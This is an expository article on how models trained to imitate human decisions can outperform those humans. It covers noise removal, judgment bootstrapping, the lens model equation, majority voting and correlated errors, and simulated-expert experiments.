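# Machine learning models trained on human decisions that outperform the humans

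## What it means for a model of human decisions to beat the humans

Machine learning fits a computer program, called a model, to a large set of examples until it can handle new ones. The examples are often decisions that people made, such as chess players' moves, radiologists' diagnoses, or judges' rulings on whom to release before trial. The people whose decisions serve as training data are called *demonstrators*. Training a model to reproduce the action a demonstrator took in each situation is called *behaviour cloning*. In pure behaviour cloning, the training procedure scores the model on how well it predicts the demonstrator's choice and gives it no information about whether that choice turned out well.

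A model trained to predict human decisions can make better decisions than the people it learned from. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes chess models that reached a higher rating than any player in their training games. The paper starts from the expectation that such a model can at best match the players, because training counts any move other than the player's as a mistake, even a better one. Psychologists had found a similar result half a century earlier, when simple formulas fitted to clinicians' diagnoses were more accurate than the clinicians.

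A model can outperform the people it learned from by leaving out errors that it cannot predict from the data. Suppose a judge releases nine out of ten defendants of a certain kind and jails the tenth because the judge has a headache. Nothing in the case file predicts the headache, so the best prediction for each of these defendants is release. A model that always acts on its best prediction will release all ten, and if release was the right decision, it will be more accurate than the judge. This gain depends on the model always choosing its best prediction. A model that chose at random, in the proportions it had learned, would still jail one defendant in ten, and Zhang and colleagues prove that in their idealised setting such a model never outscores its best demonstrator. They also write that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not have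 devised.

### What the model learns to predict

A hospital training a model to read scans can choose among three training targets: what one radiologist wrote about each scan, a *consensus label* that combines several radiologists' opinions on the same scan, or the real outcome from a later biopsy.

It is not surprising if a model trained on biopsy results outperforms radiologists, because it learns from facts they did not have when they looked at the scan. Evidence for this kind of success is old and plentiful. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed roughly 20 comparisons between clinicians and statistical formulas that drew on known outcomes, and the formulas won or tied every time. Outperforming humans is puzzling only for models trained on individual decisions or on consensus labels, which are discussed below.

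Training on individual decisions also differs from training on consensus labels. With individual decisions, any averaging has to happen inside the model, whereas with consensus labels, people have done the averaging before training starts. If a model trained on consensus labels beats a single radiologist, much of its advantage may come from the panel that made the labels.

What a model does well depends on whether it is trained on human choices or correct labels. *HumanDec* (2026), a study of image models, compared the two approaches in 36 configurations. Models trained on human choices better predicted other human choices in all 36. They also better predicted *which* wrong answer people would pick. Models trained on correct labels were more accurate in 22 configurations and models trained on human choices in two, with no clear difference in the other 12. So a model of human decisions does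 learn people's mistakes, at least the ones that follow a pattern.

Some studies train models on more than one target, and readers can easily mix up the results. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) trained one algorithm on what released defendants went on to do and another to predict what the judges would decide. Their best-known figures come from the algorithm trained on outcomes. Only the other one, the *predicted judge*, bears on how a model of human decisions can beat the humans.

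### Which humans it has to beat

A report that a model beat the humans can mean that it beat the average demonstrator, the best demonstrator, or the panel, which is all the demonstrators deciding each case together. The invented scores below are for three judges who each decide the same 100 cases, and for a model that gets 68 of them right.

| Who decides | Cases right out of 100 | Does the model (68) do better? |
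|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 62 | Yes |
| Judge B | 66 | Yes |
| Judge C | 70 | No |
| Average of the three judges | 66 | Yes |
| Majority vote of the three judges | 73 | No |

The 73 is what a majority vote would score if the three judges made their mistakes independently. The model outperforms the average judge, but the courthouse would do better by sending every case to Judge C than by using the model, and better still by having all three judges vote.

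*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) reanalysed the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists, who had used only eleven scores from a personality questionnaire to rate how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Accuracy was the correlation between the ratings and the actual diagnoses, where 0 means the ratings are useless and 1 means they are perfect. The typical model of a psychologist scored .31, which beat the typical psychologist (.28) but not the averaged ratings of all 29 psychologists (.35) or the best single psychologist (.39).

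The best of the 29 models reached .43, higher than any human in the study. But picking it out required the true diagnoses, and a formula fitted directly to those diagnoses did better, at .46. Goldberg looked for other ways to choose which psychologist to model, such as how predictable each one was or how closely each agreed with the group, but found none that worked reliably.

Zhang and colleagues reserve *transcendence* for beating the best demonstrator, which is a much stronger claim than beating the average one. Comparing the model with a panel is also informative, because the panel's combined judgment already benefits from the averaging that gives the model its advantage. The average demonstrator is still a fair comparison, because having a panel judge every case is expensive, and most patients and defendants get one clinician or one judge, seldom the best one.

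### Noise and knowledge in a bail hearing

Whether a model of a judge does better than the judge depends on which parts of the judge's decision-making the model doesn't reproduce. For example, an American judge may have to decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. By law, the judge must base this decision on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. Suppose the model has only a file listing the defendant's age, the charge, past arrests and missed court dates, while the judge has the same file and a few minutes with the defendant in the courtroom.

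Some of the variation in the judge's rulings is *noise*, meaning that it has no relation to the right answer and differs between people or occasions. *When noise mitigates bias in human–algorithm decision-making* quotes Kahneman and co-authors' definition of noise as "undesirable variability in judgments of the same problem". The effect of the headache is noise, and so is the luck of drawing a strict judge instead of a lenient one. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan describes both kinds in criminal justice, where different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently and a single judge's treatment shifts from day to day. Averaging over many decisions shrinks noise, a process called *denoising*, because unusually harsh and unusually lenient rulings offset each other.

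A *shared error* survives the averaging. If nearly every judge in the courthouse gives too much weight to the current charge and too little to missed court dates, a model trained on their rulings will consistently make the same mistake. Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser made this point in 1965, in a passage that Goldberg quotes, writing that where judges have common misconceptions about a piece of information, a simulation of the judges will misuse it too. Whether an error is shared depends on whose decisions the model is trained on. If only one judge is unreasonably hard on car thieves, a model of that judge alone will keep the quirk, while a model of the whole courthouse will mostly lose it.

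Suppose the model, working from the file, puts the chance of release at 90%, and the judge orders jail. The gap between the prediction and the ruling is the *residual*, the part of the decision that the model fails to predict. A headache might have affected the judge's ruling. Or the judge might have heard the defendant mutter a threat at a witness. The threat is *private information*, a fact the human knew that is missing from the model's data. Rambachan, who studies bail decisions in New York City, allows that judges may learn useful things in the courtroom that no dataset records. The judge may also have noticed a telling combination of facts in the file that the model was too simple to capture.

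Court records don't show whether a judge jailed a defendant with a promising file because the judge had a headache or because the defendant made a threat. A model that acts on its own predictions of what judges will do ignores the residual, which is the difference between those predictions and the judges' actual decisions. Ignoring it improves decisions if the residual came mostly from irrelevant influences like headaches, and makes them worse if it came mostly from relevant information like threats. Finding out which requires checking the residual against what actually happened, however well the model predicts judges.

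Early evidence on bail suggests that information the model lacks helps some judges and misleads others. Kleinberg and colleagues concluded from their predicted judge that judges seem to respond to noise as if it were signal. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of judges who overrode an algorithm's recommendation did worse than the algorithm when they did so, and most of them did no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm and were more likely to be using relevant private information. The weaker judges were more likely to overreact to highly salient events.

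### Judgment bootstrapping

*Judgment bootstrapping* means replacing an expert with a simple statistical model of that expert's judgments (it is unrelated to the resampling method that statisticians call the bootstrap). A researcher collects an expert's ratings of some cases, finds the weighted sum of the recorded facts that best reproduces those ratings, and uses that formula to rate new cases. Henry Wallace, later Vice-President of the United States, anticipated the method in a 1923 article on what goes on in the mind of a corn judge. According to *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, J. Scott Armstrong's history of the method, researchers in several fields took it up in the 1960s without knowing of one another until the psychologist Robyn Dawes reviewed their work in 1971. In Goldberg's study, 86% of the formulas were more accurate than the psychologists they modeled, and 72% still were when the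 formulas were built on a tenth of the cases and tested on the rest. Dawes found the same effect in graduate admissions at the University of Oregon. The admissions committee's ratings correlated .19 with the faculty's later ratings of the students, and those of a model of the committee correlated .25, though the committee's figure rests on only 23 students. The gains are usually small. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) pooled 52 judgment tasks and found the models more accurate in 42 of them, by an average of .07 in correlation. For tasks with expert judges the average was .03, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

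In 1971 Dawes explained the effect much as the headache example does, saying that experts follow valid principles poorly and the formula keeps the principles. By the end of 1972 he had changed his mind. "I was wrong," he said in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972). He had asked an assistant to build formulas with random weights, fixing only whether each fact should count for or against, and to do this 10,000 times for each of several sets of data. On average these did about as well as the models of the experts. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compares results from five studies. The random formulas beat the modelled experts in three and lost in two, while formulas that weighted every fact equally beat them in all five. So the experts' sense of exactly how much each fact matters was contributing little. The formulas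 needed people to choose the facts and the direction in which each one counts, and they added a consistency that people lack. This suggests that a model takes less from an expert than Dawes first thought, but the effect is still real, and a model of the expert still learns those directions from the expert.

Goldberg ran his own test of the consistency explanation. If the formulas win by removing noise, a model of the averaged ratings of all 29 psychologists should do no better than the averaged ratings themselves, since averaging has already removed most of the noise. As predicted, the panel's average scored .35 and the model of it scored .33.

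A weighted sum misses any pattern in which one fact changes the meaning of another, so some of an expert's real skill ends up in the residual. Current models are flexible enough to learn many of these patterns. They also have far more data to learn from. Goldberg had 861 patients, while Zhang and colleagues used about a billion chess games. Games also have exact scores, which settle who played better. In some courts, cases are assigned to judges almost at random, so researchers can compare strict and lenient judges on similar defendants.

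The largest change from the early experiments to the courtroom is in what the humans know. Dawes pointed out in 1972 that the human and the formula had the same recorded facts in the contests he reviewed. The psychologists in Goldberg's study never met the patients. The humans in those experiments had no private information, so a formula lost little by discarding the residual in their judgments. A judge in a courtroom has seen the defendant and may have information that the formula lacks.

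## The mathematics of averaging out error

For numerical ratings, psychologists have an equation that shows when a formula will beat the expert it imitates. Choices, such as chess moves or diagnoses, can't be averaged, but a model can pick the most common one instead. This removes scattered errors very effectively but makes widely shared ones worse.

### Ratings and the lens model equation

Suppose a psychologist rates several hundred patients on how likely each is to relapse, using a file of recorded facts (psychologists call them *cues*), and researchers later learn who relapsed. The researchers can then find two weighted sums of the cues: the one that best reproduces the psychologist's ratings, and the one that best predicts the outcomes. Brunswik described judgment this way in 1952, under the name *lens model*, and Tucker published the matching equation in 1964. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007),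 in *Determinants of linear judgment*, write it in this form:

r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1−R_e²)·√(1−R_s²)

Every symbol stands for a correlation.

- r_a is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between the ratings and the outcomes.
- R_e is the correlation between the outcomes and the weighted sum that best predicts them. It measures how predictable the outcomes are from the cues.
- R_s is the correlation between the ratings and the weighted sum that best reproduces them. Researchers call it consistency.
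- G is the correlation between the two weighted sums. It equals 1 when the judge weights the cues in the right proportions.
- C is the correlation between the two residuals, meaning the part of the ratings and the part of the outcomes that the weighted sums miss.

The equation follows from splitting both the ratings and the outcomes into a fitted part and a residual. If both are rescaled to have a variance of 1, the fitted part of the ratings has standard deviation R_s and the residual has standard deviation √(1−R_s²). The same holds for the outcomes, with R_e in place of R_s. In a least-squares fit, a residual is uncorrelated with any weighted sum of the cues. Ratings and outcomes can therefore correlate only through their fitted parts, which contribute G·R_e·R_s, and through their residuals, which contribute the rest.

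A model of the judge keeps the fitted part of the ratings and discards the residual, so the term containing C disappears. R_s becomes 1 because the model applies its weights the same way every time, which leaves an accuracy of G·R_e.

A judge with G = 0.8, R_e = 0.7 and R_s = 0.8, whose residual is pure noise (C = 0), has an accuracy of 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.448, while the model's accuracy is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If the residual contains some knowledge, the judge does better. The two square roots are 0.714 and 0.6, so every 0.1 of C adds about 0.043 to the judge's accuracy. The judge therefore matches the model when C reaches about 0.26, even though only about 7% of the variance in the residual is then related to the outcome and the rest is noise.

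In the bail example, the judge's headache lowers R_s but adds nothing to C. A threat that predicts trouble also appears in the outcome's residual, so it raises C.

Mistakes in weighting the cues lower G, and the model reproduces them. A formula fitted to the outcomes themselves would reach R_e, 0.7 in this example, so the judge's misplaced weights lower the model's correlation with the outcomes by 0.14.

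### How much knowledge the residual holds

Setting the two accuracies equal gives the value of C at which the judge catches up:

C = G · R_e/√(1−R_e²) · √((1−R_s)/(1+R_s))

The better the cues predict the outcomes, the more the judge must know beyond the cues to match the model. A more consistent judge needs less of this extra knowledge, because the model has less inconsistency to remove. *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models* (Camerer, 1981) combined similar algebra with published results and concluded that replacing judges with models of themselves improves judgments slightly under almost any realistic conditions. It also concluded that people can apply the method "blindly" where they have no outcomes to check against.

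Karelaia and Hogarth later tested these conditions on 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers, covering almost 320,000 judgments. The table gives their averages and the break-even value of C, calculated from the formula above. This value is a rough guide, since applying a formula to averages need not give the average of its results.

| Judges | G | R_e | R_s | C | C needed to match the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
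| All tasks | .81 | .79 | .80 | .05 | .35 |
| Novices | .83 | .81 | .79 | .03 | .39 |
| Experts | .68 | .74 | .83 | .17 | .23 |

Across all tasks, the judges' average accuracy was .55 and their models' was .64. Novices fall far short of the break-even value. Experts come close to it, and putting the experts' averages into the equation gives .48 for the judge and .50 for the model. This small gap is consistent with the one Kaufmann and Wittmann found for expert judges.

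The tasks explain some of this. In many of the experiments, the researchers generated the outcomes from the cues, so there was nothing else for the judges to know. When a paper on such an experiment didn't report C, Karelaia and Hogarth assumed it was zero. C averaged .03 where researchers gave judges the cues and .13 where judges had to find or assess the cues themselves. The model's advantage was also larger when researchers provided the cues, when the cues overlapped less, and when judges had little expertise and no chance to learn. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) cites an average C of .08 and leaves C out of its analysis as too small to matter. C is the most important number to measure in a courtroom, where the judge may have private information.

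Camerer's advice has some recent support. Hardy, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving out-of-population prediction*, asked 1,440 Americans recruited online to estimate the average monthly high temperatures of cities around the world, without feedback, and fitted a model to their estimates. Replacing their estimates with the model's improved accuracy. The gain was largest for cities in the Southern Hemisphere, the hardest of the three groups of cities, where the seasons are reversed and the participants probably knew least. This matches the larger gains for novices in the older experiments. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* also cites three studies in which the method improved companies' production decisions.

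The equation has two limits. G·R_e describes how well the model performs on the cases used to fit it, and Karelaia and Hogarth warn that only a test on new cases can establish its accuracy. Correlation also does not detect ratings that are consistently too high or too low. If a psychologist rates every patient 20 points too high, r_a does not change, and a model of that psychologist will also rate everyone 20 points too high. If a hospital admits every patient above a fixed score, this error can change who is admitted.

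### Choices and the perfect imitator

For choices, Zhang and colleagues use an idealised setting. Each training case x goes to one of k experts, with equal chances, and that expert gives an answer y. Expert i gives answer y with probability f_i(y|x). Each answer earns a reward, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and an expert's score is the average reward over the test cases. Training pushes the model to assign high probability to the answers that the experts gave. With unlimited data, the best possible imitator learns the experts' average frequencies:

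f̂(y|x) = (1/k)·[f_1(y|x) + … + f_k(y|x)]

Suppose this model answers at random in the proportions it has learned. Its expected reward is a weighted sum of those probabilities, so its expected score is the average of the experts' scores. An average cannot exceed its largest member, so a perfect imitator never beats the best expert, which is Proposition 1 of the paper. Trained on the three judges who got 62, 66 and 70 cases right, the model would get 66. That beats the weakest judge, but choosing one of the three judges at random would do equally well on average.

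To do better, the model has to depart from the frequencies it learned. *Sampling temperature*, written τ, controls how far. Language models commonly raise each learned probability to the power 1/τ and rescale the results to add up to 1. Suppose the learned probabilities of three answers are 50%, 30% and 20%. At τ = 1 they stay the same. At τ = 0.5 they become 66%, 24% and 11%, and at τ = 0.1 the leading answer gets more than 99%. Zhang and colleagues instead apply the exponential function to the probabilities themselves, but in both versions the model always gives its most probable answer in the limit as τ approaches zero.

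Since each expert contributes equally to the learned frequencies, the most probable answer is the one that wins a vote among the experts, with each expert's vote divided according to how often that expert gives each answer. Zhang and colleagues call this a majority vote, although the winner needs only more votes than any other answer. By Proposition 2, the model beats the best expert at every temperature below some threshold if and only if a model that always gives the most probable answer beats that expert. This is because the model's score approaches the vote's score as the temperature τ falls, so if the vote scores strictly higher than the best expert, the model does too at every low enough temperature.

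The vote can be right even when each voter is usually wrong. Suppose two doctors see the same kind of patient, and each gives the right diagnosis 40% of the time. When they are wrong, Doctor A always says "flu" and Doctor B always says "allergy". A model trained equally on both doctors assigns 40% probability to the right diagnosis and 30% to each wrong one. At τ = 1 the model is right 40% of the time, like the doctors, but as τ approaches zero its accuracy approaches 100%.

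### One noisy expert, or several specialists

Proposition 3 covers a single expert who knows the right answer but sometimes answers at random. Suppose there are ten possible answers and the expert picks randomly among all ten in 90% of cases. The right answer still comes up 19% of the time, through knowledge (10%) or luck (9%), while each wrong answer comes up 9% of the time. A model that has learned these frequencies and always picks the most frequent answer is never wrong, even though the expert it learned from was wrong 81% of the time. This works without a crowd of experts because the errors average out over one person's many decisions.

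Proposition 4 concerns several specialists, each perfect in one area and guessing at random everywhere else. With five specialists, ten possible answers and cases spread evenly over the five areas, each specialist scores 28%. On each case, one specialist gives the right answer and the other four spread their guesses evenly over all ten. The right answer therefore gets 28% of the votes and each wrong answer gets 8%, so the model that picks the most probable answer is again always right. It outperforms every specialist as long as the test cases come from at least two areas, because if they all came from one, the specialist in that area would already be perfect.

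The guesses have to be random for this to work. If the four outsiders never find the right answer and each gives the same wrong one 30% of the time, that wrong answer gets 24% of the votes and beats the specialist's right answer, which gets 20%. A model that gave more weight to whoever usually handles such cases could avoid this, but Proposition 4 gives every expert an equal vote.

These propositions rest on strong assumptions. They require that all the experts face the same distribution of cases and that each is equally likely to have answered any given case. They also require that every possible test case can appear in training, that the data are unlimited, and that the model can represent any pattern of frequencies. In real records, most cases occur once and are decided by one person, so there are no other decisions on the same case to average. A trained model has to pool decisions on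 cases that it represents as similar, and the propositions do not cover whether it groups them well. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this gap for chess, where most positions after the opening are unique, and test by experiment whether the propositions hold in chess.

### Majority votes and trap cases

The Marquis de Condorcet published the basic result on voting, the *jury theorem*, in 1785. If voters choose between two answers, err independently, and are each right more than half the time, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. Eleven voters who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 75% of the time, and 101 such voters do so about 98% of the time. If each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. With eleven voters who are each right 40% of the time, the majority is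 right 25% of the time.

With unlimited data, a model that always gives the most probable answer behaves like an infinitely large jury. For each kind of case, it gives the answer experts choose most often, even when that answer is wrong. Its accuracy is therefore the share of cases in which more experts choose the right answer than any single wrong one.

An invented example shows the effect on shared errors. On ordinary cases, experts are right 60% of the time, and their errors scatter over many answers. Other cases are traps, which mislead most experts in the same way. On traps, experts are right 30% of the time and choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If the share of traps is s, the experts score 0.6(1−s) + 0.3s, which is 0.6 − 0.3s. The model gets every ordinary case right and every trap wrong, so it scores 1 − s.

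| Share of trap cases | Experts | Most-probable-answer model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| 4/7 (about 0.57) | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 0.7 | 0.39 | 0.30 |

When traps make up a fifth of all cases (s = 0.2), the model's accuracy is 0.80 and the experts' is 0.54, even though the model gets every trap case wrong and the experts get 30% of them right. The model stays ahead until traps make up 4/7 of all cases, so it can be much more accurate overall while failing completely on a substantial minority of cases.

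Whether that trade is good depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Out of 100 cases with 20 traps, the model gets 32 more ordinary cases right than an expert but 6 fewer traps. If a mistake on a trap does more than about five times as much harm as a mistake on an ordinary case, the expert is the better choice despite the lower score. Mistakes on traps could easily be the more harmful ones, such as missing a rare cancer that looks benign.

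Low temperature also hides the disagreement among doctors. In a hospital where 30% of doctors get a misleading case right, a second opinion might expose the mistake, but asking the model again will produce the same wrong answer. The model's learned probabilities still assign 30% to the right answer, though someone who sees only its chosen answer can't tell.

### Errors that go together

Averaging many ratings has the same weakness when the raters' errors correlate. Suppose N ratings have errors of equal size, and any two of those errors have a correlation of ρ. Averaging them removes as much error as averaging this number of independent ratings:

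N/(1+(N−1)ρ)

In *Model Capability Dominates*, Nitarach (2026) applies the formula to a language model's repeated attempts at the same mathematics problem and calculates that, at ρ = 0.3, eight attempts are worth about 2.6 independent ones. Adding more ratings soon stops helping, because the equivalent number of independent ratings can never exceed 1/ρ.

| Correlation ρ | 8 ratings | 100 ratings | Unlimited ratings |
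|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 100 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

If the raters' errors correlate at 0.1, averaging a million ratings from a hospital archive removes no more error than averaging ratings from ten independent raters.

The formula is exact for averages of ratings but only a rough guide for votes. In the trap example with s = 0.2, the correlation between two experts' mistakes is only about 0.06. (It is above zero because when one expert is wrong, the case is more likely to be a trap, so another expert is more likely to be wrong too.) If the wrong answers on the difficult cases were instead scattered, so that none was as common as the right answer's 30%, the experts' accuracy would stay at 0.54 and the correlation at 0.06, but the accuracy of the most-probable-answer model would rise from 0.80 to 1.00. For choices among many answers, how often experts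 agree on the same wrong answer matters more than how often they are wrong together.

When a question has only two answers, people who are wrong together necessarily agree, and correlation sets a firm limit. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, prove this for groups of language models, but the argument applies to any voters. They give each question a hidden difficulty that affects every voter, and each voter some separate noise. A voter errs when the combination falls below a threshold. With infinitely many voters the separate noise cancels out, but on the hardest questions more than half of the voters still err, and the majority errs with them. The error rate cannot fall below

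Φ(Φ⁻¹(1−α)/√ρ)

where α is the accuracy of a single voter, ρ is the correlation between the voters' hidden scores, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a score into a probability. For voters who are right 70% of the time, the floor is about 5% at ρ = 0.1 and about 17% at ρ = 0.3. No cleverer way of combining the votes can go lower.

The floor does not depend on assuming a bell curve. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) derive one from a simpler model, in which a common shock makes a set of attempts succeed or fail together. The floor in that model is ρ times the error rate of one attempt. They also point out that none of this is new to statistics, since Ladha had already worked out the jury theorem for correlated votes.

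Nitarach's experiments seem to include real trap cases. In its best result, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b solved 42 of 50 olympiad-level problems by majority vote over eight attempts at each. The competition's hosts estimated that, given 20 attempts, the same model would find the right answer at least once on about 45.5 of them. Nitarach attributes the difference to right answers that lost to a more common wrong one, but some of it must also arise because the estimate allowed more attempts.

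### When every demonstration is correct

The cases so far have one right answer, but many tasks have several, and then a vote can pick a wrong answer even when experts are usually right. Suppose an expert asked for a proof gives a valid one 60% of the time, divided equally among five different proofs, and gives one tempting invalid proof 20% of the time. Each valid proof has a probability of 12%, so the most probable answer is the invalid one. A model that imitates this expert perfectly would be right 60% of the time at temperature one and never at temperature zero.

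In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) show that imitation can go wrong even when the demonstrator never makes a mistake. They study *maximum likelihood*, the standard training method, which chooses the model that gives the demonstrated answers the highest probability. The learner has a list of candidate rules for which answers are correct. One of the rules is true, but the learner does not know which.

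The paper's simplest example has two possible answers, 0 and 1, and two candidate rules. Under the strict rule only 0 is correct, and under the lenient rule both answers are. The strict rule is true, so every demonstration is a 0. But a demonstrator who followed the lenient rule and always chose 0 would have produced the same data. Maximum likelihood can therefore select a model that answers 0 to every question in the training data and 1 to every other question. If nearly all the test questions are new, that model's accuracy is close to zero, however many examples it trained on. A person would see that 0 is the safe choice because it is correct under both rules. Maximum likelihood doesn't favor a model that always answers 0, because the model that answers 1 to new questions fits the training data equally well.

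Joshi and colleagues prove that assuming the demonstrator chooses evenly among all the correct answers does not always fix this. For example, suppose a question has 200 possible answers. Under the true rule, 101 of them are correct, and under a false rule, 100 are, with only one answer in common. The demonstrator always gives that answer. Its probability is 1/100 under the false rule and 1/101 under the true rule, so maximum likelihood selects the false rule. A model that then chooses evenly among the false rule's answers is right 1% of the time.

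Neither example contradicts Zhang and colleagues. With unlimited data on every case, there are no new questions, and a model that can represent any pattern of frequencies would copy the demonstrator. Maximum likelihood is also reliable when the demonstrator's habits belong to a small known set of possibilities. Joshi and colleagues show that its shortfall against a perfect demonstrator then shrinks in proportion to the number of examples. The trouble arises when the rules for what is correct are simple but the demonstrator's way of choosing among correct answers has no simple description.

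For that situation they offer a different learner, which starts by giving each candidate rule a weight of 1. For each question, it adds up the weights of the rules under which each possible answer is correct, and gives the answer with the highest total. It then receives the demonstrator's answer, but is never told whether its own was right. It discards every rule under which the demonstrator's answer would be wrong, and doubles the weight of each remaining rule under which its own answer would be wrong.

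The learner nevertheless makes few mistakes. With each mistake, it discards at least as much weight as it adds, because its own answer had at least as much weight behind it as the demonstrator's. The total weight therefore never grows. The true rule's weight doubles with every mistake, so after M mistakes it is 2^M, which cannot exceed the starting total, the number of rules. With a million candidate rules, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes. Without the doubling, a majority vote among the surviving rules can make almost half a million mistakes in the worst case.

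This guarantee covers the number of examples but not the amount of computation. If the candidate rules are all the possible settings of a large neural network, no computer could store a weight for each one. The aim is also more modest than transcendence, since the learner is only meant to come close to its demonstrator, and nobody can outscore a demonstrator who is always right.

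## Experiments with simulated experts, where the truth is known

Researchers can seldom tell from court files what the right decision was, and almost never why a judge got one wrong. In a simulation, the researcher chooses both the correct answers and the mistakes the experts make. If a model trained on those experts outperforms them, the researcher can change one thing about the mistakes, such as whether the experts share them, and check whether the model still does better.

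### An invented encyclopedia

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a fictional world of about 25,000 people, places and other entities, connected by about 54,500 facts. They copied the structure of a real database and had a language model invent all the names, so no model could have learned the answers in earlier training. A typical fact is "The place of death of Glimmerhold is Galadron Abyss."

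Each simulated expert has a personal version of this world in which some of the facts are wrong. The researchers' program makes a fact wrong by replacing one of the two names in it with another of the same type, such as one country with another. The experts then write paragraphs, each listing one expert's beliefs about one entity. Abreu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on these paragraphs and asked it to complete the true facts, counting only exact matches as correct.

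They used this world to study three ways in which a model can outscore every expert it learned from:

- *Skill denoising* removes errors that differ from one expert to the next.
- *Skill selection* follows different experts on different topics.
- *Skill generalisation* combines facts from several experts to answer a question that none of them could answer alone.

In the denoising experiment, every expert knew the same fraction of the facts, and the program drew each expert's errors independently. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the model got more than 80% right when it always gave its most probable answer. At a sampling temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%, in line with Proposition 1.

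The model could outperform the experts because their wrong answers were scattered. On a typical fact, about 20 of the 100 experts gave the true answer. The other 80 mostly gave different wrong answers, so no single wrong answer came near 20 votes.

The number of experts matters because each expert's beliefs are fixed. An expert with the wrong place of death for Glimmerhold repeats it in every paragraph, so more text from the same expert won't expose the mistake. If no two experts ever make the same mistake and ties are broken at random, a vote among five experts who each know 20% of the facts is right about 34% of the time, a vote among ten is right 65% of the time, and a vote among 100 is almost always right. GPT-2 recovered most of the facts that a perfect vote would have.

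### Following whoever knows the topic

Abreu and colleagues write that non-experts often have the same misconceptions, which denoising doesn't remove. A model can still do well if the people who understand a topic write most of the text about it.

The case of two experts, a and b, shows how much better they have to divide the work. For a question x, let r_a and r_b be the experts' expected scores, and let g_a and g_b be the shares of the training text on that question that each expert wrote. A perfect imitator at temperature 1 scores g_a·r_a + g_b·r_b. Since the shares add up to 1, this equals

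½(r_a + r_b) + ½(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)

Averaged over all the test questions, the first term is the midpoint between the experts' average scores, R_a and R_b. The better expert is above that midpoint by half the gap between them. Therefore

model − better expert = ½E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] − ½|R_a − R_b|

where E means the average over test questions. The model wins only if the experts write more where they are better, and by enough to make up for the gap between them.

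Suppose a lawyer is right on 90% of legal questions and 30% of medical ones, a doctor has the reverse accuracies, and the test has equal numbers of both kinds of question. Each expert scores 60%. If each writes 80% of the text in their own field, the lawyer's accuracy minus the doctor's is 0.6 on legal questions and −0.6 on medical ones, and so is the lawyer's share of the text minus the doctor's. The product of the two differences is 0.36 in both fields. The model gains half of that, or 18 percentage points, and scores 78%. If both experts write equally about everything, the model scores 60%, the same as each expert. If each writes only 20% of the text in their own field, it scores 42%.

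Abreu and colleagues prove that the model can beat both experts only if E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] is above zero, where r is an expert's share of the text in a field and g is the expert's accuracy in it. A positive value does not guarantee that the model will beat both. Suppose the lawyer is right on 90% of legal and 70% of medical questions, the doctor is right on 30% and 80%, and each writes 60% of the text in their own field. The expectation is 0.07, but the model scores 71%, which is well below the lawyer's average of 80% (the doctor's is 55%).

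This gain can occur even at temperature 1. Proposition 1 rules out a gain at that temperature only because of its assumption that every expert is equally likely to have answered each case, which makes g_a − g_b zero. It also doesn't matter whether the wrong answers are scattered or shared, since the formula contains only the experts' scores. Lowering the temperature can add to the gain. If the lawyer and the doctor in the first example have those same chances on every question, the right answer always makes up 78% of the text, and a model that gives the most probable answer is always right.

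To test selection, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 clusters and gave each expert a different accuracy in each cluster. The setting α controlled how closely the experts kept to what they knew. At α = 1, an expert wrote down a fact with a probability equal to their accuracy in its cluster. At α = 0.8, the lowest value tested, an expert who knew nothing about a cluster still wrote down one in five of the facts that came up in it. The model's accuracy rose with α and, with enough experts, became nearly perfect, even when each expert knew only 1% of the world.

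Covering every fact takes many such experts. If each expert knew a random 1% of the facts, 100 experts would together miss 37% of them, and 500 would miss less than 1%. The experiment is also easier than the situation that motivated it. Its description includes no misconception shared by the experts, only facts corrupted as before, so some of the gain may have come from denoising.

### Questions no expert could answer

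To test generalisation, Abreu and colleagues used experts who each knew a single cluster and made no mistakes. Each test question needed two facts from different clusters. One expert might know who wrote a film and another which award that writer had won, so neither could say which award the film's writer had won. The researchers switched to a larger model, Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters, and trained it on the experts' paragraphs. To show it what two-step questions look like, they also trained it on up to 80,000 two-step facts that each lay within one expert's knowledge.

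| Method | Accuracy on questions that cross experts |
|---|---|
| Guessing the most common answer of the right type | 20% |
| Standard training | 34% |
| Single facts also reworded in several ways | 37% |
| Model writes out the intermediate step first | over 60% |

These results are much weaker than the others. The model recalled the single facts almost perfectly but usually failed to combine them without writing out the intermediate step. Rewording the two-step examples made no difference, and in preliminary tests larger models helped little.

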